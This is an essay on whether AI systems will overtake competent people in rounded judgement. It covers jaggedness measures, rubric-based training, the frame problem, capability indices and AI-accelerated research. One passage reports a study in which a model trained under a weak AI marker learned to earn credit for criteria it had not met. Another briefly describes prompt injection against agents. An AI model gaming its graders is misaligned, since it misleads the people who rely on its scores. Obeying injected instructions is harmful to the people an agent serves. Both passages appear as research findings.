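Combining many narrow programs might produce breadth. Suppose the space agency planning a Jupiter probe buys one program to find routes, one to estimate costs, one to calculate the risk of accidents and one to predict public opinion. Each does its job better than any person.

People still have to choose a suitable program for each question. They also have to frame the question, because the route program needs an objective function and can't evaluate whether the one it has is sensible. In the contest to tour Jupiter's moons, people did most of that work before the search began.

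The programs' results may also support different decisions. If the cheapest route sends a plutonium-carrying probe back past the Earth, all four programs could be correct about the propellant, the cost, the risk of a leak and the number of voters who object, and the agency would still not know whether to take that route. A fifth program would help only if it could choose and frame questions and weigh the answers across all these subjects, in which case it would no longer be a specialist.

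Claims about whole companies need care for the same reason. OpenAI says that an unreleased model produced its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified the proof. As AGI Society observes, a single system may not be able to do what several achieve together.

But a general model that can call specialist tools may be the coordinator that a collection of such tools lacks. *Working with Anthropic's new model feels like being a patron* (Toohey, 2026) describes how Ethan Mollick asked Anthropic's model Fable for a map of travel times. From one prompt, Fable set cheaper models to gather 2,200 flights and rail schedules, wrote the code and tested its own work. *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Fable's successor, Fable 5.2, was asked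 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and produced one that starts up on a laptop.

Researchers can also score how well an agent chooses tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a Tool Dexterity Index that gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that used the best tool seven times in ten, misused one once and ignored a better one twice would score (7 − 1 − 1)/10, or 0.5. The index works only where people agree which tool was best, and it doesn't measure whether the agent weighed propellant against public consent sensibly.

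Hendrycks and colleagues have a different objection. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another, as when a search tool hides a model's inability to recall facts reliably. They are right that this can mislead anyone trying to measure the model. But people use notebooks and calculators too, and the space agency would care more about the quality of the final decision than about which component produced it. The tool-using model is good evidence that software can coordinate specialists, but an operating system that starts up doesn't show whether the model coordinates them with good judgement.

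### Measuring jaggedness

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4% on AutomationBench, another of the tests in OpenAI's results. Those figures alone don't show that its abilities are uneven, because people might find the second test harder as well. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore compare each score with human results:

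z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Here x_i is the model's score on task i, μ_i is the average human score and σ_i is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores vary. A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average person. To stop one extraordinary result from swamping the rest, they cut off every z at a limit, such as 3 and −3. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

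J = √( (1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)² )

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the z-scores. An index of 0 means the model's lead over people, or its shortfall, is the same size on all N tasks.

The worked example uses Google's Gemini models. On a mathematics contest, people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z was (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, and the model scored 41%, so its z was −1.02. Its index was 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had a slightly higher z in mathematics, 2.29, and a much higher one on the puzzles, 0.47, so its index was lower, at 0.91.

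This example, which Morris and colleagues present as an illustration of the method, covers only two tasks, so the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The human baselines also differ, because the mathematics scores came from people with expert skill and the puzzle scores did not. The example shows that Gemini caught up on one kind of puzzle, which is far too little evidence to conclude that AI in general is becoming less jagged.

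A hypothetical chess engine scores +3 for chess and −3 for each of four other tasks, such as writing a letter, planning a journey, settling a quarrel and drawing up a budget. Its average is −1.8. The chess score is 4.8 above that average and each of the others is 1.2 below it, so the engine's index is √((4.8² + 4 × 1.2²)/5), or 2.4, close to the maximum of 3.

Now suppose the engine also masters Go, shogi, draughts and backgammon, and the tester adds all four to the list. Its average rises from −1.8 to 0.33, slightly above the human average, and its index rises to 2.98, although it is still just as bad with budgets. A machine that scored −3 on everything would have an index of 0, indicating a perfectly smooth profile. The index therefore means little without the average and a good reason for the choice of tasks.

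Rounded judgement is hard to include in the index because the formula requires a score for every task, and decisions like the one about the Jupiter mission have no agreed score. If testers leave such decisions out, the index could fall to zero while the machine's political judgement remained poor.

### A high average or a high floor

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate the overall score as the arithmetic mean of ten scores, so ten points for mathematics make up for ten missing points for memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero because one of its scores is zero.

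Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system should be called generally intelligent if it retains nothing from one session to the next, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They write that a machine that scored 90% but had no lasting memory would have a form of "amnesia", and they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison is a better argument for requiring a minimum standard in every ability than for averaging scores across abilities, as they do.

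*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) sets a very strict minimum standard for superhuman AGI. The system must outperform people in at least one game, never do worse than them in any, and never use a strategy that experts judge below average. "Game" here has its mathematical sense, which includes bargaining and other dealings between people. Stockfish meets the first condition and fails the other two. Morris and colleagues also treat generality as a minimum standard, but a less demanding one.

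Whether a machine meets a minimum standard of competence also depends on how often it must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every version of a question correctly on every attempt. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved vision. The exam included only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. It is still good evidence that a model can have an ability and not use it reliably.

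The argument for judging a machine by its average ability is that people don't meet a strict floor in every skill either. A surgeon who can't fill in her own tax return is still considered intelligent, and she can hire an accountant. A machine's average is a reasonable guide to its value if a person or another program can cover its weak spots, but if it works alone for a week, the floor matters more because one bad step can spoil everything that follows. The scenario is about a floor, since a machine could be far better than people on average and still fit the forecast if its rounded judgement stayed below a competent person's.

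Mollick's phrase "Jagged AGI" falls awkwardly between the two views. In April 2025 he used it for models that were superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026 he was calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI "as good as most human experts" at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). He writes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, and his examples include lapses of taste and judgement.

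"Jagged AGI" is nearly a contradiction in terms if generality means a high minimum level of ability across tasks, but if it means a high average, the phrase just describes an AGI with an uneven profile. Mollick's definition excludes dealing with other people, which leaves out much of politics. He uses the label to describe the present and wonders how long the phase will last, a line that Downes highlights in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026).

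### Whether people are generally intelligent

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, think the debate starts from a mistake, because human intelligence isn't general either. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking, recognising things and planning. Those tasks feel easy, and people forget how specialised they are. Chess feels hard because people are bad at it. The researchers argue that even Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can easily run a program that beats him.

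Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain doesn't have to be good at everything to be general, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can master only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

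That answer is sound, but no agent could meet the standard it sets. Most possible problems have no pattern to learn and no practical importance. An ordinary adult can learn many of the tasks that people face, such as cooking, driving, comforting a friend and reading a balance sheet, while Stockfish can only play chess. This difference in breadth remains, whether or not "general" is the best word for it.

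Goldfeder and colleagues also conclude that AI should specialise. They want the field to aim for systems that can quickly learn to outdo people at any important task, and they cite a theorem that no single learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is about performance averaged over all possible problems, including those without any pattern. Useful tasks have a lot in common, which is why one language model can write both a contract and a computer program. So the theorem doesn't show that a specialist will always beat a broad system at the work people want done.

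Their argument doesn't undermine the scenario, which doesn't depend on people being general in any absolute sense. The standard for machines is a competent adult, who can learn to manage a town's budget even if she could never master most of the tasks a mathematician might define.

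## The case that people will keep the lead in judgement

Several writers think that machines will remain worse than competent adults at some decisions, such as how to run a town's budget or whether to pay for a space mission. Some of their arguments are about how machines learn and could weaken as training methods improve, but others are about what judgement is, and better training would not answer those.

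### Late and disputed results

AI has advanced fastest where its answers can be checked quickly. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, gives coding, mathematics and weather forecasting as examples, since all three offer plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Feedback in cancer research is slow because researchers have to try treatments on living bodies, which take years to respond. A cleverer machine might choose better treatments to try, but the results would still take years.

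He illustrates the value of feedback with the race to build the first aeroplane. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River in 1903. The Wrights tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, so they could correct their mistakes cheaply before anyone flew.

Decisions about public money have even worse feedback than cancer research. Finding a route for the Jupiter probe meets all four conditions that chess and trajectory design share, and deciding whether to pay for the probe meets none of them:

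| Condition | Finding a route | Deciding whether to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Gravity works the same way every time | Governments, partners and prices change during the project |
| Exact simulator | Equations give the path with tiny errors | Nobody can calculate how a parliament will react to rising costs |
| Agreed score | Propellant burnt, with a penalty for lateness | Astronomers and the treasury disagree about what success is |
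| Cheap, harmless trials | Software can fly millions of imaginary probes | One real mission costs a fortune and takes years |

Even a successful mission wouldn't settle whether the decision was right, because nobody would know what a telescope could have found for the same money. A machine that learns from scored trials would therefore get very few of them, and people would still disagree about how to score each one.

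But people get the same poor feedback. A finance minister sees the results of only a handful of budgets, while a language model has read about thousands. If people still judge budgets better, they must know something else that helps, perhaps from years of bargaining with colleagues and relatives. Poor feedback is therefore a good reason to doubt that machines will outclass everyone at funding decisions, as AlphaZero did at chess, but a much weaker reason to expect them to remain worse than a competent person.

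### Substitutes for a score

Developers can also try to supply the missing score, for example by collecting people's preferences between pairs of answers and training a second model to predict them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models often rely on superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting.

They used written marking criteria instead. For each medical question, an AI system wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, guided by a reference answer. Another model then marked each attempt. In the simplest version, the score is:

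r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. Suppose a question about chest pain has one criterion of each type. An answer that tells the patient to call an ambulance (essential), explains angina (optional) and avoids advising him to wait (pitfall), but doesn't ask about his medicines (important), scores 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. The model in training writes 16 answers to each question, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

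Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on an AI judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. For that version, the judge read the criteria and gave a single overall mark instead of adding up fixed weights.

A further experiment is more relevant to judgement because it tested AI-written criteria with and without a reference answer. Training on direct ratings gave a score of 23.9%. Training on the criteria gave 32.0%, rising to 35.9% when the AI system had seen a reference answer. Criteria therefore help even without a reference answer, but they help more with one. Doctors can often supply one for chest pain, but the astronomers and the treasury would each write a different one for the Jupiter decision.

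Models also learn to satisfy the criteria without giving better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with either a weak or a strong AI marker and checked the marking with three more capable models. Under the weak marker, the model kept earning credit for new criteria that it hadn't met. In medicine, the share of new credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typically, the marker had accepted half of a two-part requirement or given credit for something the answer only hinted at. With the strong marker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

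Better marking did not solve the whole problem. The three checkers preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the strong marker on 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but much more long-winded and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. About 90% of the weight in the criteria they analysed went to things an answer should include, because these are easier to list than all the ways an answer can mislead. A policy paper could fail in the same way, by mentioning every consideration and giving the trivial ones as much space as the serious ones.

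These results come from small models, with one training run per set-up and AI judges, so they don't show how badly the best current systems are affected. Developers are also working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found models exploiting their criteria, and describes a method that randomly leaves out some criteria each time so that a model can't rely on any particular one. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses experts' criteria to give agents more frequent feedback. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which training on a mixture of checkable answers and written criteria beat training on either alone.

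Simulations are harder to build for politics. A simulated town would let a machine try a thousand budgets in an afternoon, but the town's designers would first have to decide how voters respond to a tax rise and how much a closed library matters, and the machine would learn their opinions on those questions.

Substitute scores work to some extent, which counts against any claim that machines can learn only from checkable tasks. The best evidence for them comes from medicine and science, where experts agree about much of what makes an answer good. We can infer little from it about decisions where people disagree about how much each consideration should count.

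### Which facts matter

People have to notice the considerations in a decision before they can weigh them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this was a fundamental obstacle to explaining the mind as a computer. He based his argument on the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

The frame problem was originally technical. Suppose a logic-based program has two rules: painting a box changes its colour, and moving a box changes its place. Somebody paints the box blue and moves it to the garden. The program can work out that the box is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because it has no rule that moving a box leaves its colour unchanged. Programmers could add a rule for everything that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of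 Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, logicians have more or less solved this version by formalising the assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Fodor's version is broader. He asked how a machine could know which of its beliefs to reconsider when something happens, given that any fact might bear on any other. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

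A council might want to save £200,000 a year by closing a village bus route. Passenger numbers are clearly relevant. The hospital's shift times may be too, if its night cleaners take the last bus home, and so may a promise the mayor made when the village school closed. Even the colour of the buses could matter, if they are the last green ones in the county and tourists come to photograph them. Officials could use a checklist, but they would have to know which checklist suited this case, and that would depend on more facts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

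One reply is that people overlook things too, so a machine needs only a sensible rule for when to stop looking. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain the hard part, which is deciding when a sensible rule would stop the search. Another reply is that a search engine needs only a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the person who typed in the words had already thought of connecting the two.

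Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version of the frame problem the "loosest and grandest" of all its reinterpretations. They ask the more modest question of how a mind that can't know in advance what will be relevant can still have reasonable expectations about it.

Language models seem to have such expectations. Fodor and Dreyfus were mainly criticising programs that store facts as sentences and apply explicit rules to them. A language model learns from its training text which considerations tend to come up together, and it will readily mention hospital shifts when asked about a village bus. Some philosophers argue that neural networks face the frame problem too. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the frame problem to language models as a written question. This test is easier than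 the council's, because whoever writes the question has already chosen which facts to include.

Fodor's argument is weak as a case for a permanent limit. People find the relevant facts well enough to run bus services, so some physical system can do it, and nobody has shown that a computer can't. The argument is stronger as a description of what makes policy difficult. However good a model is at picking out relevant facts, it will miss the mayor's promise if nobody wrote it down.

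### Having something at stake

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, argues that a machine could consider all the right facts and still not be judging. In his 2019 book he calls what computers do "reckoning", or calculation, however sophisticated. Judgement, in the University of Toronto's summary of the book, is dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that he locates the barrier in how algorithms engage with the world, so more computing power would not remove it. A person who judges cares whether her picture of the world is true and knows that something real depends on it.

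A councillor who votes to close a bus route may meet its passengers in the supermarket the next day, but a model that recommended closing it would not have to face anyone. Anthropic's model Claude once ran a small shop and sold metal cubes at a loss without looking up what they cost. An owner with nothing to lose might do the same, but incompetence would explain it equally well.

Dreyfus had made a related argument decades earlier. He observed that AI's successes came in narrow domains such as chess, where designers know in advance which facts can matter, while people cope with situations that keep changing. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he held that people understand the world by being involved in it, as when a cook grabs a pan that is about to boil over without first going through facts about pans.

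Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was more concerned with what people *should* let machines do. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by following rules, from choosing, which requires judgement. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled in an interview (Riley 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*) that Weizenbaum also worried about people trusting computers too much and giving up control to them. That worry would still apply if machines gave good advice, and if anything would be more pressing.

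The best reply to Smith is that the scenario concerns the quality of decisions. If a model's advice about bus routes turned out as well as the councillors' own, the passengers would be just as well off, even though the model didn't care about them. Smith could answer that people who care about the truth make better decisions because they double-check their figures and admit when they are unsure. But researchers can test whether a machine does those things. If it does them as reliably as a person, Smith's distinction gives no reason to expect worse decisions, though it may still be a good reason not to call the result "judgement".

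### Conflicts of values

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, separates questions of fact from questions of value. In a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, he writes that anyone would choose an AI over a doctor if it were demonstrably better at recognising cancer in a test result. He considers a country's immigration policy different because it has no single right answer. There is also no factual answer when one neighbour's right to play music conflicts with another's right to quiet. Schneier expects that machines may apply the rules once people have settled them, and pass the hard cases back to people.

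The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a similar division in *Prediction Machines* (2018). They treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, and they use "judgement" to mean working out how much each possible outcome is worth. They argue that judgement becomes more valuable as that cost falls, because people have more predictions to act on.

The bus route shows how the two parts fit together. Suppose a model forecasts a 50% chance that volunteers will start a minibus service if the route closes. If they don't, 80 people will lose their only way of getting to hospital. If the council values each person's access at v pounds a year, the net benefit of closing the route is:

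200,000 − 0.5 × 80 × v

Closing the route produces a net benefit of £40,000 if v is £4,000 a person, and a net loss of £40,000 if v is £6,000. A better forecast could change the 0.5 or the 80, but no forecast can determine what v should be.

A machine could still use surveys, or what the council has paid for similar services, to estimate the v that people would choose. One of Schneier's readers went further, arguing that once a society decides how to combine its members' values, there probably is a best answer, and AI might find it more easily than people would. That is right, but deciding how to combine those values is the political question. Cleaners who work nights and taxpayers who never take the bus will want different methods. The same reader also doubted that people are very good at such questions, since their answers can depend on the weather or on whether they have had lunch.

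The argument from values also proves less about ability than it seems to. If immigration policy has no right answer, a minister can't be better than a machine at finding it. She may have a better claim to decide, because voters chose her and can remove her, but a machine without that authority could still be wiser. The remaining skill is finding a compromise that both neighbours will accept, and machines as well as people can be better or worse at that.

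### Context, adversaries and physical work

Toner argues that unevenness will last because of more practical obstacles, and she names four. The first is verification, which is the feedback argument again. One of her examples is planning a child's summer, which requires parents to fit together camps of different lengths, other parents' reviews and what the child's friends are doing. This doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to define a score for the resulting plan.

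Her second source is context. Toner contrasts a programmer, who can paste a program's entire code into a language model, with a colleague who manages the finances of their research centre at Georgetown University. The colleague has to use several awkward websites, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ring when something needs an exception. Much of what she knows isn't written down, and the people she rings help partly because they know her.

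The third source is adversaries. Nobody is trying to trick a scientist's AI assistant, but armies have enemies, and anything on the open internet has to deal with hackers. They can attack an AI agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read. Politics is full of adversaries too. If a council let a model award its grants, applicants would soon learn to write whatever the model scored highly.

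The fourth is physical work, which is part of more jobs than it might seem. An event planner can do most things online but still benefits from walking round the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments, works out why they fail and builds new ones. An experienced colleague could advise him by video, but Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI system giving equally good advice without decades of tinkering experience.

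Context and adversaries matter most for rounded judgement. Machines lack context partly because they lack access to it, and that gap should shrink as organisations let agents read their email and sit in on meetings. A new human treasurer doesn't know whom to ring either, and learns by asking. Adversaries are likely to be harder to deal with, because they adapt to each new defence.

Toner still thinks AI could overtake people in the long run. She says it is probably improving in many of these areas and that none of them is impossible for it. She compares AI's progress to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. Anyone can predict that the temperature will eventually even out, but swirls of hot and cold remain for a long time, and people will have to live through the equivalent period with AI.

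### Melanie Mitchell's doubts

Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that people draw the wrong conclusions from AI's successes. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with Quanta Magazine, she objects to treating a job as a list of separate tasks. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon replace radiologists. Ten years later there is a shortage of them, although AI systems can beat doctors on tests of reading scans. The shortage is strong evidence against Hinton's timetable but weaker evidence that radiologists have better judgement, because growing demand for scans or rules about who may sign a diagnosis could also cause it.

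She also distrusts high scores, because a system can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. She says one AI system could answer questions about scientific diagrams without seeing them, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her account of a 2025 talk, describes how her group asked three leading models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule they had used. When the models got a puzzle right, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Those models are now old, but the concern applies particularly to policy, because a method that works for the wrong reason tends to fail when circumstances change.

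In March 2026 Mitchell told Riley that she didn't think language models yet had the kind of "world model", an internal understanding of how things work, that people use to deal with novelty. She also said that people owe their generality more to the society around them than to their individual intelligence. This is a promising explanation of how ordinary adults manage to run towns, since they can rely on colleagues, auditors and complaints from residents. But an AI system working in the same town hall could get some of the same help, such as residents' complaints.

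The evidence behind claims of a human lead also goes out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, July 2026) lists unfamiliar problems among the areas where people keep a decisive advantage, citing puzzles on which leading systems had scored below 5% in 2025. GPT-6 Astra's results on the newer ARC-AGI-3 have since overtaken that evidence. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that the human advantage has been "shrinking benchmark by benchmark". They also list knowing when one is likely to be wrong, which is closer to judgement. They cite a 2024 study in which language models usually gave their confidence as 80% to 100%, whether or not they were right, but newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

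Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that AI's success in mathematics might mean machines are on their way to taking over everything, or it might resemble Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which led to little outside chess. The comparison with Deep Blue is imperfect because, unlike it, the language models that now prove theorems can also draft a council's budget, though not yet well.

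## The case that the lead will soon be gone

Researchers who expect the human lead in judgement to disappear within a few years point first to the wide range of tasks that today's language models can do. They add that AI's abilities tend to improve together, and that AI now speeds up AI research.

### One model, many subjects

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists what the model did before its release. It designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The same model can also do everyday tasks, such as explaining a tenancy agreement.

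This breadth weakens the argument from poor feedback. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model first learns from people's writing, so it can pick up a good deal about how they weigh a bus route against a tax rise before anyone scores its decisions. A shortage of scores may still slow its improvement after that.

The best reply is that a model can attempt every task and still not do the work well enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for an employee. This is good evidence that being able to attempt a wide range of tasks doesn't yet make a model competent at them, though it comes from one workplace and a single month.

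### Abilities that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed a general factor, an underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. If AI systems have one too, and judgement depends on it, a model that improves at mathematics should also get better at judging budgets.

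A simple check is whether different tests rank models in the same order. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests give the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a coding test predicts a model's rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as a second mathematics test does.

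A more thorough method is principal component analysis. It combines a model's scores x₁, x₂, … into a weighted sum:

c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The computer picks the weights that make c vary most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It then looks for a second sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If the tests had nothing in common, no single sum would capture much of the variation.

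In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half of the variation in scores. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it measures something like being good at everything. The second component barely stood out from what random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at office tasks and operating a computer but weak at understanding video and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as typical of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

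Epoch AI warns that release dates inflate such correlations, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated across a primary school because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words won't make her taller.

The analysis therefore leaves two explanations open. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one ability lies behind all the scores, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want many skills and developers pay for each one. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models of the time did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

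Judgement would improve almost automatically in the deep world, but in the contingent world somebody would have to produce training material for it. That is hard for the same reasons that feedback on public decisions is poor. Epoch AI adds that even in the contingent world, developers have the money to keep raising scores on every benchmark if they can get the right data.

Researchers also disagree on how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study in 2023 found a single general factor and another found three, mainly because the studies tested different models and their benchmarks covered too few kinds of task.

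### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes an index that puts models on one scale of general capability. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, including some that are now too easy for the best models and others that the old models never took. The underlying model has this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from tests that several models have taken. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 14 points above that difficulty would score about 80% if, for example, a were 0.1, and about 98% if a were 0.3.

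The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by Epoch AI, and the scale has no maximum. The best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. The trend starts near 137 with OpenAI's o1-mini, so 14 points a year would have brought the record to about 167 by then. Fable 5.2 was about half a year ahead of the trend. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had scored 162 in June, with a margin of error of three or four points.

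The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. Going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in cleverness as going from 85 to 100, because the modelling assumptions determine the size of each step. The index directly measures a tendency to get high scores on benchmarks.

The benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's two components test very little rounded judgement. They cover science questions, mathematics, programming, puzzles, games, design software, video and computer use. The Agent Company, which simulates office work, comes closest to testing judgement, but each of its tasks has a marking scheme. None of the benchmarks requires a model to decide between considerations whose importance is in dispute, so the index could keep rising for years without any improvement in judgement.

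The timing of the speed-up supports this doubt. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it. Developers train those models largely on problems with checkable answers, so progress may have sped up most on that kind of problem, as the sceptics would expect.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI can do AI research, a weakness that would have taken people twenty years to fix might take two. The best evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October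 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

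Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. He also notes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

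Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, makes the boldest version of the argument. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose half of past progress came from better methods and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

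Researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour L and experimental computing power K matter equally:

research output = √(L × K)

Tripling the output with the same K takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the figure at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. She writes that if better AI keeps speeding up research, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

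That extrapolation stacks several rough assumptions on an estimate that already ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. The most important objection here, from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life".

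Faster research would help AI develop better judgement if the obstacle is a lack of good training methods. AI researchers might, for example, find written marking criteria that models can't exploit, though feedback on public decisions would stay slow. Research also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which experiments should get scarce computing time. If AI took over those decisions and progress stayed fast, that would be evidence that it had judgement in at least one field.

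### Earlier claims about human insight

People have often overestimated how much a task depends on human insight. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took nineteen.

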